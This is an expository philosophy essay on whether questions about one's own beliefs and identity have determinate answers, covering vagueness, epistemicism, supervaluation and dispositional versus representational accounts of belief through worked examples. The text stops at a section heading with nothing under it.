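# Whether questions about one's own beliefs and identity always have determinate answers

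## What it means for a question to have no determinate answer

A question has a determinate answer when the facts and the question's meaning together make one answer correct, whether or not anyone can find out which. Most people assume that questions about their own beliefs and identity have determinate answers. They may struggle to say whether they still believe something, or whether they would survive some drastic change, but they suppose that either yes or no is correct. Philosophers have doubted this on several grounds, which are less related than one might expect.

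Suppose a man learned at school that Canberra is the capital of Australia. He would still pick it from a list, but if someone asks him without warning, he says Sydney. Does he believe that Canberra is the capital? Or suppose a machine is about to make an exact copy of a woman, and she says, "I will wake up in the room on the left." Two people will wake up, one in each room, and both will remember saying this. Or suppose someone who must reply truthfully, with a yes or a no, is asked, "Will you answer no to this question?" If she says yes, her reply is false because she has not answered no. If she says no, her reply is also false because she has just answered no.

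If these questions lack answers, they do so for different reasons. The word "believes" may be too imprecise to settle whether the man believes his half-forgotten lesson. The word "I" may have more than one possible referent. The last question is clearly worded, and the problem comes from answering it.

### Ways a question can fail

Often a question has an answer that nobody knows. A claim is indeterminate, by contrast, when it is neither definitely so nor definitely not so. Rosa (2025), in *Rejecting the Question*, compares asking whether Arnold Schwarzenegger likes porridge with asking whether Alice, the heroine of Lewis Carroll's story, likes it. Schwarzenegger either does or doesn't, and one could ask him, so the claim that he likes it is merely unknown. Carroll wrote nothing about Alice and porridge, so in Rosa's view neither "yes" nor "no" is true of her, and the claim that she likes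 it is indeterminate. Someone who sees this rejects the question, which means treating it as if none of its direct answers were true. Being on the fence is different, because it means thinking that one of the answers is right.

A question can seem to have no determinate answer when it does have one, and people who call it indeterminate too early stop looking for the answer. For example, "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" sounds unanswerable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that the tail begins where the rib cage ends.

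When a word is vague, investigation can't always settle whether it applies. If nobody can tell by eye whether a boy is obese, his mother may settle the question with a scale and a tape measure. But if she has every relevant measurement and the doubt remains, it comes from the vagueness of the concept of obesity.

Ambiguity is easier to resolve than vagueness. "Child" can mean anyone's offspring or only a young one, so a woman with three grown sons might say that she has three children or that she has none. She need only ask which sense the speaker means. A speaker can choose either sense and still speak literally, but he can't make "child" literally mean a person under eighteen just by intending it. Choosing a sense therefore removes the ambiguity but not the vagueness. Rosa adds that if nothing in the conversation determines the sense, the words may not express a question at all, in which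 case there is nothing to reject.

Some questions assume something false. According to a definition by the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on questions, a question presupposes a statement if that statement must be true for the question to have any true answer. The woman at the copying machine might ask "Which of the two will be me?", which presupposes that exactly one of them will. If neither will, the reply "neither" would correct her question instead of answering it, but it would still state a definite fact about her future. So a question's false presupposition is poor evidence that anything is unsettled.

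Asking a question can also change its answer. "Are you thinking about your left foot?" makes you think about your foot, so the answer becomes yes, though a moment earlier it would have been no. The question had a determinate answer at both times, but asking it can't reveal the earlier one.

Some questions have no consistent reply. *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever* (Rabern and Rabern, 2008) describes truthful gods who are asked such questions and cannot truthfully answer yes or no. There can still be a fact of the matter. If a god is asked whether it will answer no and stays silent, a bystander can truly report that it did not answer no.

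### A worked example: who is tall?

Philosophers have studied vagueness more closely than any other case, because a question can still seem to have no answer when all the relevant facts are known. According to *Vagueness* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whether a man of 180 cm is tall "has no absolute answer". Suppose that ordinary usage allows three ways of making "tall" exact for grown men, called precisifications, with cut-offs at 178, 180 and 183 cm. (Real usage allows many more, and which ones it allows is itself vague.) Here is how these three precisifications classify four men.

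| | Tall from 178 cm | Tall from 180 cm | Tall from 183 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 170 cm | not tall | not tall | not tall |
| Ben, 179 cm | tall | not tall | not tall |
| Carl, 182 cm | tall | tall | not tall |
| Dan, 190 cm | tall | tall | tall |

Everyone agrees about Adam and Dan. The theories disagree about Ben.

Supervaluation counts a sentence as definitely true only if it is true on every precisification, and definitely false only if it is false on every one. "Ben is tall" is therefore neither. But "Ben is tall or Ben is not tall" is true in all three columns, so it is definitely true, and so is "If Ben is tall, Carl is tall". The method keeps the theorems of ordinary logic. It also allows a general claim to be true when no instance of it is, which Robert Williams's *Vagueness* (2012) calls perhaps disturbing. For example, the claim that somewhere in this line-up a tall man stands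 next to a man who is not tall is definitely true, because it is true in every column. But no particular pair definitely fits that description, since the pair is Adam and Ben in the first column, Ben and Carl in the second, and Carl and Dan in the third.

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. On this view, one column is correct, and if it is the middle one, Ben is not tall. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that nobody could know this, because knowledge can't rest on luck and the exact cut-off depends on how millions of people happen to use the word. If they had used it very slightly differently, the cut-off would have been on the other side of Ben. So a person who correctly believes that Ben is not tall could easily have held the same belief and been wrong. Measuring Ben more precisely would not help her, because she was not missing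 information about his height.

A third option is a logic with truth-value gaps, in which a sentence gets 1 if it is true, 0 if it is false and 0.5 if it is neither. "Not" subtracts the value from 1, "and" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher. "Ben is tall" and "Ben is not tall" both get 0.5, so "Ben is tall or Ben is not tall" also gets 0.5, and the gap theorist, unlike the supervaluationist, does not count it as true. The claim that there is a dividing line gets 0.5 too, which is an advantage for anyone who finds that claim absurd. The drawback is that "Either Ben is not tall or Carl is tall" also gets 0.5, although Carl is taller than Ben and it is hard to see how the sentence could fail to be true.

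Hartry Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, states a short argument that the epistemicist must be right, using the question whether a certain Joe is rich. Joe is rich or he is not. If he is rich, it is a determinate fact that he is rich. If he is not, it is a determinate fact that he is not. So there is a determinate fact either way. The same reasoning works for any yes-or-no question, including "Do I believe this?" and "Will that person be me?"

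There are two ways to resist this argument, and each means rejecting a step that looked obvious beforehand. Field rejects the first step. He declines to accept that Joe is rich or not rich, but he doesn't claim that Joe is neither. The supervaluationist accepts the first step but rejects the move from "rich" to "determinately rich". In the table, Ben is tall in the first column, but he isn't *definitely* tall even there, because for that he would have to be tall in all three columns.

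Field argues that epistemicism erases a distinction that science needs. Some details of the interior of a black hole may be facts that nobody could ever check. On the epistemicist's view, whether Joe is rich is a hidden fact of the same general kind, which an omniscient god would presumably know. Field finds this "beyond belief". Many people share this reaction, but it does not identify a mistake in the epistemicist's argument, and the epistemicist can reply that, of the three views, only his leaves ordinary logic and the ordinary notion of truth unchanged. So showing that "believes" or "same person" has borderline cases does not yet show that any question about belief or identity lacks an answer.

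A word can also be indeterminate without describing a matter of degree. Before Newton, people said that one thing was "heavier than" another without distinguishing mass from weight. Near the ground, things with more mass also weigh more, so nothing in their usage decided between the two. Suppose a rock on the moon has more mass than a rock on the earth but weighs less. Field thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether the moon rock is "heavier" as those people used the word. This differs from ordinary ambiguity, because they could not have said which sense they meant. "Same person" might be a similar word, since bodies and memories stay together in everyday life. Some disputes about survival might then be over what the philosopher Derek Parfit called empty questions, whose possible answers describe the same facts in different words.

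### When the world itself is unsettled

The indeterminacy so far has come from words, but some philosophers think the world itself could be unsettled too. In *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, Barnes and Williams (2009) define this kind of case as one where it is indefinite whether something is so, and the indefiniteness comes from the world rather than from how anyone represents it. A rough test is whether something would still be unsettled, and not just unknown, if every word were perfectly precise. If it would, at least part of the indeterminacy did not come from the words. An open future is a common candidate. Perhaps nothing now settles whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, however carefully we define "sea battle".

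Barnes and Williams take such indeterminacy to be basic, as some people take the passage of time to be, and offer no account of what it consists in. Sceptics complain that they can't understand the notion, and the reply is that even small children can recognise indefinite cases before they have any theory of where the indefiniteness comes from. That seems enough to make the idea intelligible, but it gives no reason to think that the world contains any examples. The view doesn't require an exotic logic, since Barnes and Williams build a version in which every claim is either true or false and it is merely unsettled which. Jessica Wilson, in *Indeterminacy in the World*, objects to treating indeterminacy as a choice between several precise states of affairs. Her alternative starts from the relation between a general property, such as red, and its specific forms, such as scarlet. On her account,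 Mount Everest would have a boundary without having any one exact boundary.

Identity is a hard case for the view that the world itself can be indeterminate. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing, which two mugs from the same factory are not, even if they are exactly alike. It is what people care about when they ask whether some future person will be them. In 1978 Gareth Evans published an argument that numerical identity can't be indeterminate in the world itself. If it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*, then *b* has the property of not being definitely *a*. But *a* lacks that property, because *a* is definitely *a*. Since one has a property the other lacks, *a* is not *b*, and the question had an answer. The argument does not work if "*a*" is a vague name, since the indeterminacy could then be in the words, and some logicians reject one or another of its steps. Still, it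 is riskier to claim that the world leaves it indeterminate whether a future person will be me than to claim that the word "me" is not precise enough to settle the question.

### Credences, predictors and oracles

A credence is a degree of confidence, measured from 0 to 1. Someone who knows a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. Philosophers disagree about what credence one should have that Ben is tall if one knows his exact height and knows that he is a borderline case. An epistemicist treats the uncertainty as ordinary ignorance. If she thinks the three cut-offs are equally likely, her credence is one third that Ben is tall and two thirds that Carl is. Some people who believe in degrees of truth recommend a credence of about 0.5 that a man in the middle of the borderline range is tall. Field recommends 0 for both "Ben is tall" and "Ben is not tall".

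Santorio and Williams (2022), in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, show that Field's answer is hard to avoid. They start from the plausible principle that anyone who is certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinate. So anyone who learned for certain that Ben is tall should then be certain that he is determinately tall. It follows that one's credence that Ben is determinately tall can't be lower than one's credence that he is tall. But someone who already knows that Ben is borderline has credence 0 that he is determinately tall, so she must also have credence 0 that he is tall.

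Santorio and Williams do not accept this conclusion in every case, and they suspect that the usual rules for learning from new information may need changing. One of their reasons is that if it were indeterminate whether a future person will be me, having a credence of 0 that they will be would mean regarding their pain as certainly not mine, which few people would find sensible.

Two imaginary figures help distinguish questions with hidden answers from questions with none. A predictor is a being or machine that forecasts what a person will do. It can be wrong, and the person may hear the forecast and react to it. An oracle knows every relevant fact and tells the truth. If we ask an oracle whether Ben is tall and epistemicism is correct, it can answer yes or no, telling us something no human could have found out. If there is a gap instead, the oracle can't truthfully give either answer, even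 though it knows all the facts.

A predictor might do well at predicting what people will *call* Ben, because verdicts on borderline cases follow patterns. The philosopher Diana Raffman predicted that people who move along a series of very similar shades will resist switching back once they have switched from one colour word to another. If they go from blue to green and then return, they should call some shades "green" that they called "blue" on the way out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experiment she ran with two psychologists confirmed this. A predictor who knew the order of the shades could use this pattern to predict people's answers. The result doesn't settle whether those shades *are* green, since an epistemicist can say that people cross a hidden line without noticing it.

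### Why change is not enough

People change their minds, their bodies and nearly everything else about themselves over a lifetime, but this alone doesn't mean there is no settled fact about what they believe or who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) uses the example of a metal plate that is round at one time and square at another. Nothing can be round and square at once, but the answer to "Is the plate round?" is yes at the earlier time and no at the later one. It can be numerically the same plate throughout, though it is no longer exactly as it was.

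A question's answer can change over time without ever being indeterminate, and it can be indeterminate without changing. Suppose we list dates and write the correct answer to the question next to each. The answer changes if two dates have different answers, and it is indeterminate if some date has no answer. If a man changes his mind about God every morning, the answer to whether he believes in God differs from one day to the next, but every day has an answer. Ben is 179 cm tall from the age of twenty to the age of sixty, so if there is no determinate answer to whether he is tall on one day in that period, there is none on any other.

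Change implies indeterminacy only with a further premise, such as that the transition is gradual and has no boundary. A one-day-old human being is a child, and a person 36,500 days old is not. If "Is she a child today?" had a yes-or-no answer on every date, there would be a day when she was a child and a next day when she was not. Most people find this incredible and would rather say that the question has no answer on some dates. But gradual change alone does not leave a question without an answer. A lamp can fade smoothly from full power to nothing, and "Is it giving more than half its full light?" still has an answer at every instant because the question specifies an exact line. The question about childhood lacks an answer on some dates only if neither the facts nor the use of the word "child" supplies such a line, and epistemicists hold that there is one.

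The other possible source of indeterminacy is a term that must cover several times. "Was the plate round this week?" is awkward to answer if somebody hammered it square on Wednesday, but one can ask about each day instead. This doesn't work for some terms. Saying that a man believes honesty pays usually describes how he thinks and acts over months. If he is scrupulous in spring, cheats in autumn and wavers throughout, it isn't obvious that there is a yes-or-no answer about whether he believes it on any particular day. "Will that person be me?" is by definition about two times, so choosing a single date can't simplify it. If being the same person consists in physical and psychological connections, which can be stronger or weaker, some intermediate cases may have no determinate answer. If it consists in something that doesn't come in degrees, such as having the same soul, the question could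 have a sharp answer however much the person changes.

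## When it is unclear whether someone believes something

If a man is scrupulous in spring and cheats in autumn, whether he believes that honesty pays depends on what a belief is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to believe something is roughly to take it to be true, and a person can do this without thinking about it at the time. Most people believe that they have heads, though they seldom think about it. Philosophers have four main accounts of what a belief is, and each allows for questions with no determinate answer for a different reason.

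### Four accounts of belief

Suppose Cynthia believes that there is beer in her fridge. Representationalists, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, hold that her mind contains a representation with that content, perhaps an inner sentence, which combines with her desire for a beer to make her go to the kitchen. They often picture a "belief box" that either contains the sentence or doesn't. If this picture were literally true, nearly every question about belief would have a determinate answer, though finding it might require looking inside the brain.

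The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued against this picture for more than twenty years. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), he calls its strictest version "industrial-strength" representationalism, the view that a representation is either wholly present or wholly absent, apart from brief or rare exceptions.

Even the strict version seems to allow some unclear cases. Cynthia also believes that her fridge contains fewer than 100 bottles of beer, fewer than 101, and so on, and she can't store a separate sentence for each of these endless beliefs. The usual solution is that she stores a few core beliefs and tacitly believes whatever she can swiftly derive from them. But this seems to give people too many beliefs. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can swiftly work out that 112 isn't divisible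 by 3. Schwitzgebel thinks that most people don't believe this until they do the sum. And if some derivations are neither clearly swift nor clearly slow, it will be indeterminate whether a person tacitly believes their conclusions, even if it is always definite which sentences are in the box.

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, starts from what he calls a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of tendencies that people associate with a belief. If Cynthia believes that there is beer in the fridge, she will tend to say so when asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, feel surprised if she finds none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Someone who has all of them believes it, and someone who has none doesn't. In between, the more of them a person has, and the more central they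 are, the more apt it is to say that she believes it. Having a tendency can also be a matter of degree, which adds vagueness. Schwitzgebel (2001), in *In-Between Believing*, describes people in the middle of this range as in an "in-between state of belief", where it isn't quite accurate to say that they believe the thing or that they fail to believe it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a third view, that believing something is behaving, or being prone to behave, in ways that other people can usefully interpret by attributing that belief. What goes on inside doesn't matter. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* gives the example of a figure made of solid balsa wood. If it somehow always acted like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous, it would believe that they are hideous. Dennett emphasised that behaviour can fit an interpretation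 only partly, and on his view no inner fact could then settle whether the person has the belief.

On the fourth account, to believe something is to have a credence in it above some threshold. Philosophers disagree about where to put the threshold. Some require certainty, while others think that a person can believe something with a credence below 0.5. Beddor, in *Unsettled Belief*, argues against requiring certainty with the example of Abby. She tells a taxi driver that she believes her flight leaves from terminal 7 but isn't sure, and then checks her phone. One reply is that Abby is speaking loosely, like someone who says "It's 3:00" at 3:01. But "It's 3:00, but really it's 3:01" sounds wrong, while "I believe it's terminal 7, but I'm not sure" sounds fine. This is good evidence that the ordinary threshold is below 1, though it doesn't show how far below.

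### A belief that fades over a year

Suppose Nadia once lent a book to a friend. On 1 January her credence that the friend was Tom is 0.95. As her memory fades, her credence falls by the same amount every day, and a year later it is 0.60. After *d* days it is 0.95 − 0.35 × *d*/365. Suppose also that ordinary usage allows any of three thresholds for belief, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and that a credence exactly at the threshold counts as belief.

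| Date | Nadia's credence | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 | Does she believe it was Tom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes | definitely yes |
| 1 April | 0.86 | no | yes | yes | no determinate answer |
| 1 July | 0.78 | no | no | yes | no determinate answer |
| 1 October | 0.69 | no | no | no | definitely no |
| 1 January, a year on | 0.60 | no | no | no | definitely no |

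The last column uses supervaluation, treating each threshold as one way of making "believes" precise. Up to and including 22 February, the last day on which her credence is at least 0.9, Nadia definitely believes that it was Tom. From 19 September, when her credence drops below 0.7, she definitely doesn't. On the 208 days in between, the question has no determinate answer. It is still definitely true that there was a last day on which she believed it, because there is one on every threshold (22 February, 6 June or 18 September). An epistemicist would say that one of these dates is correct.

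A conversation can sometimes set the missing threshold. If Nadia's flatmate only wants to know whom to ask about the book, the threshold may be 0.7, and the sentence "Nadia believes Tom has it" is true on 1 July. If the flatmate is about to accuse Tom of stealing it, the threshold may be 0.9, and the same sentence is false. Many linguists treat "tall" this way. On this view, the question has no answer only when nothing in the conversation sets a threshold.

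The length of the unclear period depends on which thresholds are admissible. If certainty were admissible, there would be no date on which Nadia definitely believed that it was Tom. If 0.5 were admissible, there would be no date on which she definitely didn't. But a philosopher who says that belief requires certainty usually means that this is the correct account, not one permissible reading among several. Only the way people use "believe" could make the word vague, not disagreement among philosophers.

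Some philosophers reject thresholds. They think that to believe something is to treat the question as settled, and that someone with a credence of 0.95 may still treat it as open. On this view, Nadia's belief could end on a definite day, when she stops taking it for granted that Tom has the book, whatever her credence. Abby's case is a problem for this view too, since she seems to believe that her flight leaves from terminal 7 while treating the question as open.

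### Half-forgotten facts

One number describes Nadia's state of mind on any given day, but Schwitzgebel thinks many real cases are not this simple. In 2002 he was forgetting the telephone number of his last apartment in Berkeley. At first he could rattle it off, later it took effort, and by the time he wrote he needed a prompt. He expected that eventually he would only be able to pick it out from a list, and later not even that. He might be very confident of the number with the right prompt and have no idea without it, so a credence of 0.6 would describe neither condition. The man who says Sydney is the capital of Australia but would choose Canberra from a list is in a similar position.

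Another of Schwitzgebel's examples is his belief about the surname of Konstantin, a student who lived across the hall from him in his first year at university. He fully held the belief then, but he expects that at eighty he will not remember Konstantin at all. Between those times the belief must go from present to absent, and he finds it odd to suppose that this happens at a particular moment.

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, objects that a belief could end at a particular moment, when a memory that is still intact becomes impossible to recall. This is possible, but Rowbottom gives no evidence that forgetting works this way. The telephone number seems to have become harder to recall by stages, first without a prompt and later even with one.

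Rowbottom also points out that even in his first year Schwitzgebel would have failed to recall the name if he had been drunk enough. So if failing to recall something in some circumstances makes a belief in-between, every belief is in-between. Schwitzgebel's better answer is that a failure doesn't count against a belief if something excuses it, as physical incapacity does. No strict rule determines what counts as an excuse, but excused failures usually occur only in a narrow range of circumstances. A drunk student will recall the name again in the morning, whereas someone who is forgetting it will fail to recall it in a growing number of ordinary situations.

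Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defend representationalism by separating storage from access. If a prompt can bring back Konstantin's name, the brain must still contain it, and the person has become worse at reaching it. So whether the name is still stored has a definite answer. But they say that for a stored representation to be a belief, it must also have the right sort of influence on what a person does, thinks and feels, and that no general rule fixes how much influence is enough. They accept that it can be vague what someone really believes.

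Moore and Botterill's position is therefore closer to Schwitzgebel's than it first appears. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel accepts that representationalists can allow for in-between cases, and he blames the yes-or-no picture of belief on metaphors such as the belief box. Yet in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023, in print 2026), he counts gradual change and in-between cases among three problems for representationalism. This is a fair objection to the strict version of representationalism, but Moore and Botterill avoid it because they don't think that having the stored sentence settles whether someone believes it.

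### A man who believes in God on Sundays

Schwitzgebel describes a man, Antonio, who feels certain that God exists when he is in church, or when a child is born or a friend dies. At other times he treats religion as metaphor and would not defend the existence of God in a debate. He switches between confidence that God exists and confidence that God doesn't, depending on the setting, rather than being moderately confident throughout, as someone might be that it will rain.

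Rowbottom questions whether Antonio's feelings reveal his credences at all. The philosopher Frank Ramsey observed in 1926 that people feel almost nothing about the things they are most sure of, because they take them for granted. He suggested measuring credences by betting behaviour instead. If Antonio would accept the same bets on God's existence in church and at home, his credence hasn't changed, however much the sermon moves him.

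If Antonio's bets do change, Rowbottom thinks credences can still describe him. A credence depends on background information, so a person can consistently have a credence of 0 in a claim given some information and 1 given other information. If only his mood changes, his credence is unstable, and probably irrational, but it is still a credence. Rowbottom suggests that in-between belief may simply be a credence that is highly sensitive to context.

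This works well when Antonio is in church or in a debate, but its implications are less clear when he is mending a bicycle and not thinking about God. Schwitzgebel raises this difficulty with Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies that he does when she criticises a friend's parenting, but she suspects it when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Perhaps her credence has some definite value while she is absorbed in a client's accounts, but nothing in the story indicates what it is. Rowbottom could describe only the credences she would have in various situations. That description would closely resemble Schwitzgebel's list of her dispositions, and it would leave it just as unclear whether she believes, without qualification, that her son smokes marijuana.

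Moore and Botterill think that Antonio has two conflicting beliefs, and that the setting determines which one affects him. Rowbottom gives a similar explanation of Roshini, a teacher in another of Schwitzgebel's examples. She always leaves 1 out when she lists the prime numbers, but sometimes gives her class a definition of "prime" that includes it. Rowbottom thinks her beliefs are inconsistent, as even brilliant people's beliefs can be, and sees no need for an in-between state. This explanation is convincing for Roshini, who may never have compared her definition with her list. It is harder to accept for Antonio, because he would have to believe both that God exists and that God doesn't exist, even while mending the bicycle.

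### The professor who affirms equality

Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But when she looks at a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them makes an insightful comment than when a white student does, and the bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and wish to change. Does she believe the races are equally intelligent?

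The philosophers Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that in cases like this the person believes what she affirms. In their view, belief is the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls the automatic reaction an "alief", so Juliet would have an egalitarian belief and a racist alief. In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, a chapter in the same 2026 volume as Schwitzgebel's, Smithies holds that anyone disposed to feel convinced of something believes it. By that test, Juliet believes in equality, but the test is harder to apply to Antonio, who is disposed to feel convinced of opposite things on different days.

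Schwitzgebel (2017) replies in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that someone who fully believes a claim must not only endorse it but also "walk the walk". He doesn't conclude that Juliet believes the opposite. We can reasonably tell someone who wants to know which side she will take in a debate that she believes in equality, and tell a black student who is wondering whether to take her class that she doesn't. To give an accurate general description, we should describe her tendencies instead of giving either answer.

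Zimmerman argues from how we criticise people. When an absent-minded man takes his rubbish to where the bin used to be, it would be silly to call him ignorant or argue with him, which suggests that he doesn't really believe the bin is still there. Schwitzgebel answers that our reactions to such people are mixed. We can praise Juliet for assessing the evidence well, but not for deep egalitarian convictions, and we can criticise her for what she assumes about her students. If mixed reactions are appropriate, they support the in-between view better than the view that she simply has the egalitarian belief.

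Someone who answers with a plain yes might say that Juliet has all the tendencies of an egalitarian, but her bias stops some of them from showing. In *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, Tumulty (2014) distinguishes an inhibited tendency from a missing one. A woman who believes it will be sunny may carry an umbrella because she needs it as a prop in an acting class. She still tends to leave umbrellas at home on sunny days, and she will if the class is cancelled. Another example is a man who never goes to the circus because he has a persistent delusion that ringmasters are assassins with orders to kill him. His delusion suggests that he has no tendency to go to circuses at all.

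Juliet seems closer to the man with the delusion. Her bias affects most of her unguarded reactions, in the classroom and outside it, not just those on one odd afternoon. But she isn't exactly like him, because she argues for equality whenever the subject comes up. Schwitzgebel holds that there is often no fact about whether an explanation excuses a failure or shows that the tendency is missing, and Tumulty agrees that such cases can lack a determinate answer.

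Tumulty also rejects the rival views' assumption that whenever someone fails at one cognitive activity, she must be succeeding at another. Juliet can fall short of believing in equality without being fully in some other state, such as a racist belief or an alief. This shows that a second state isn't needed to make sense of her, though she might still have one. Moore and Botterill think she does, and suggest that tests of skin conductivity or automatic associations might detect its effects. Finding it would help explain why Juliet reacts as she does, but it wouldn't settle whether her remaining egalitarian tendencies amount to a belief.

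### Whether a further fact could decide

Schwitzgebel thinks we could know everything about Juliet or Geraldine and still be unable to say yes or no when asked whether she believes something. He compares belief to a personality trait. His character Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. Once we know when she lies and when she doesn't, it would be strange to ask whether she is honest underneath. If believing something likewise consists in having certain tendencies, then "the case is closed" once we have described them.

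The conclusion follows if belief is like a trait, and Schwitzgebel gives reasons to think it is in his recent article on superficialism, the view that only such surface facts matter to belief. He imagines an alien whose inner workings are as different from ours as possible but who recoils from plaid dungarees, thinks less of people who wear them, and would buy a pair only as a joke. Most people would say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. If a creature with inner workings like ours had none of these reactions, most people would say that it doesn't believe this. Schwitzgebel adds that we ask what a friend believes because we want to know what she will do, feel and infer, and seldom because we care how her brain stores information.

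These examples are persuasive, but in each of them the reactions are either all present or all absent. A representationalist could accept both verdicts and still say that facts about storage decide the mixed cases. Schwitzgebel also offered his account in 2002 only as a useful way of thinking about belief. He compared asking what belief really is to asking whether an ace is really the highest card, whatever the game. If that comparison is right, someone who prefers to use "belief" for a stored representation makes no mistake, and in her sense of the word there are further facts to discover about Juliet.

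The same article applies the account to language models. A model may consistently state that Paris is the capital of France and draw the right conclusions from it. But if it has no conscious experiences, it lacks an important part of the stereotype, and Schwitzgebel thinks it could be at best an in-between believer. He suggests the term "belief*" for the pattern without the experiences.

Moore and Botterill object that most beliefs have no stereotype to match. A greedy or short-tempered person behaves in recognisable ways, but what a belief leads someone to do depends on everything else she thinks and wants. Believing that it is 6.30 a.m. makes one person pull up the duvet and another run for a train. Moore and Botterill suspect that the belief that there is beer in the fridge seems to have a stereotype only because so many people like beer. Socrates drank from his cup believing that it contained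 hemlock. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena may do nothing except say so when asked, and then only if she wants to be informative.

Schwitzgebel can answer part of this objection. His stereotypes include tendencies to infer and feel as well as to act, and these tendencies hold only if nothing interferes. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will tend to conclude that he died on an island, and will be surprised to read that he died in Paris. But Schwitzgebel admits that the list of such tendencies is endless, which makes it hard to say what a "proportion" of them could be. Rowbottom also raised this problem. The objection weakens Schwitzgebel's theory of what belief is more than his claim that some cases have no answer, since Moore and Botterill also accept such cases.

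Schwitzgebel (2015), in *how in between cases of belief differ*, admits another weakness in his account: it struggles to explain what has gone wrong with many in-between believers. A woman who is outgoing at work and shy at parties has a mixed personality but hasn't made a mistake, whereas Juliet seems to have made one. Her mistake is easy to identify if she has two contradictory beliefs, since they can't both be true, but much less clear if she only partly matches a stereotype.

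### Different beliefs for different tasks

Some philosophers think that the mind is fragmented, meaning that a person has several separate bodies of information that guide different tasks. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) point out that anyone who thinks the mind processes stored information has to say how the storage is organised, and a single belief box is only one possibility.

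Schwitzgebel's example of Ellen fits this idea well. She learned Spanish at school and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but when she speaks, she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine if the anarchist is a man. On the fragmented view, one body of information guides her when she answers questions about grammar, and another guides her when she talks. The question of what guides her has a determinate answer in each case. If "What does Ellen believe about these nouns?" has no determinate answer, that is because it presupposes a single body of information behind everything she does.

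It is sometimes unclear which fragments contain beliefs. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work is closed, and immediately realises that he must take another route. The next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual. Moore and Botterill give two possible explanations. Ben may still have an older belief that the bridge is the best route, which conflicts with the new one and controls his driving. Or he may have only the new belief, and fail to use it because a habit takes over when he is tired.

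Blindsight is a harder case. People with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and report that they can't see anything in part of their visual field, but they can steer around objects there. When such a person walks around a chair, information about the chair guides her feet but not her speech. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that readers who reserve the word "belief" for states that a person endorses can read "information" instead. Everyone can then agree about what guides her walking and her speech. But whether she believes that the chair is there still depends on how many tasks a piece of information must guide before it counts as a belief, and it isn't obvious that the ordinary meaning of "belief" includes a number.

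Dividing a person's beliefs into fragments is less helpful for explaining a half-forgotten name, because the person is attempting the same task each time. He tries to recall Konstantin's name, and succeeds with one prompt but fails with another. A defender of fragments could assign a separate body of information to each prompt, but this would do little more than restate which prompts work.

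## Whether it is settled what a belief is about

Someone can definitely believe something even though it is unsettled what the belief is about. Suppose Mara sees a rabbit from her window and says, "There's a rabbit." She has none of the mixed tendencies that made it hard to say what Juliet believed. She will repeat the remark if asked and run outside to save her lettuces. Some philosophers have argued that no fact about Mara settles that her belief is about a rabbit, even though it seems obvious that it is.

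### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The American philosopher W. V. Quine approached the problem through translation. He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. They assent to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and not otherwise, so the linguist translates the word as "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is there, so is an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the rabbit. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, if he knew which local phrase meant "is the same as". But a rival translator could take that phrase to mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and both translators would then expect the same answers. Quine thought that such adjustments are always possible, so that conflicting translations can fit everything the speakers are disposed to say.

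Quine concluded that there is no fact for the linguist to discover, because he thought that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what observable behaviour can reveal. Without that premise, the linguist might only lack evidence. Quine also held that "radical translation begins at home". Hossein Khani's *Quine and First-Person Authority* explains that Quine couldn't exempt the linguist's own language. If English words had determinate meanings, the local words could have them too, and the linguist's difficulty would be ordinary ignorance.

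Mara can apply the argument to herself by translating her words into the other language with one manual and back into English with its rival. "That's the same rabbit as yesterday" might come back as "That's part of the same rabbit as yesterday." If Quine is right, nothing she is disposed to say shows that she was talking about whole rabbits. The weak point of his argument is the premise that only behaviour can fix what she means. If facts about her brain or her conscious thoughts can also help to fix it, two translations that fit her behaviour equally well may not be equally correct.

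### Addition or a rule that resembles it

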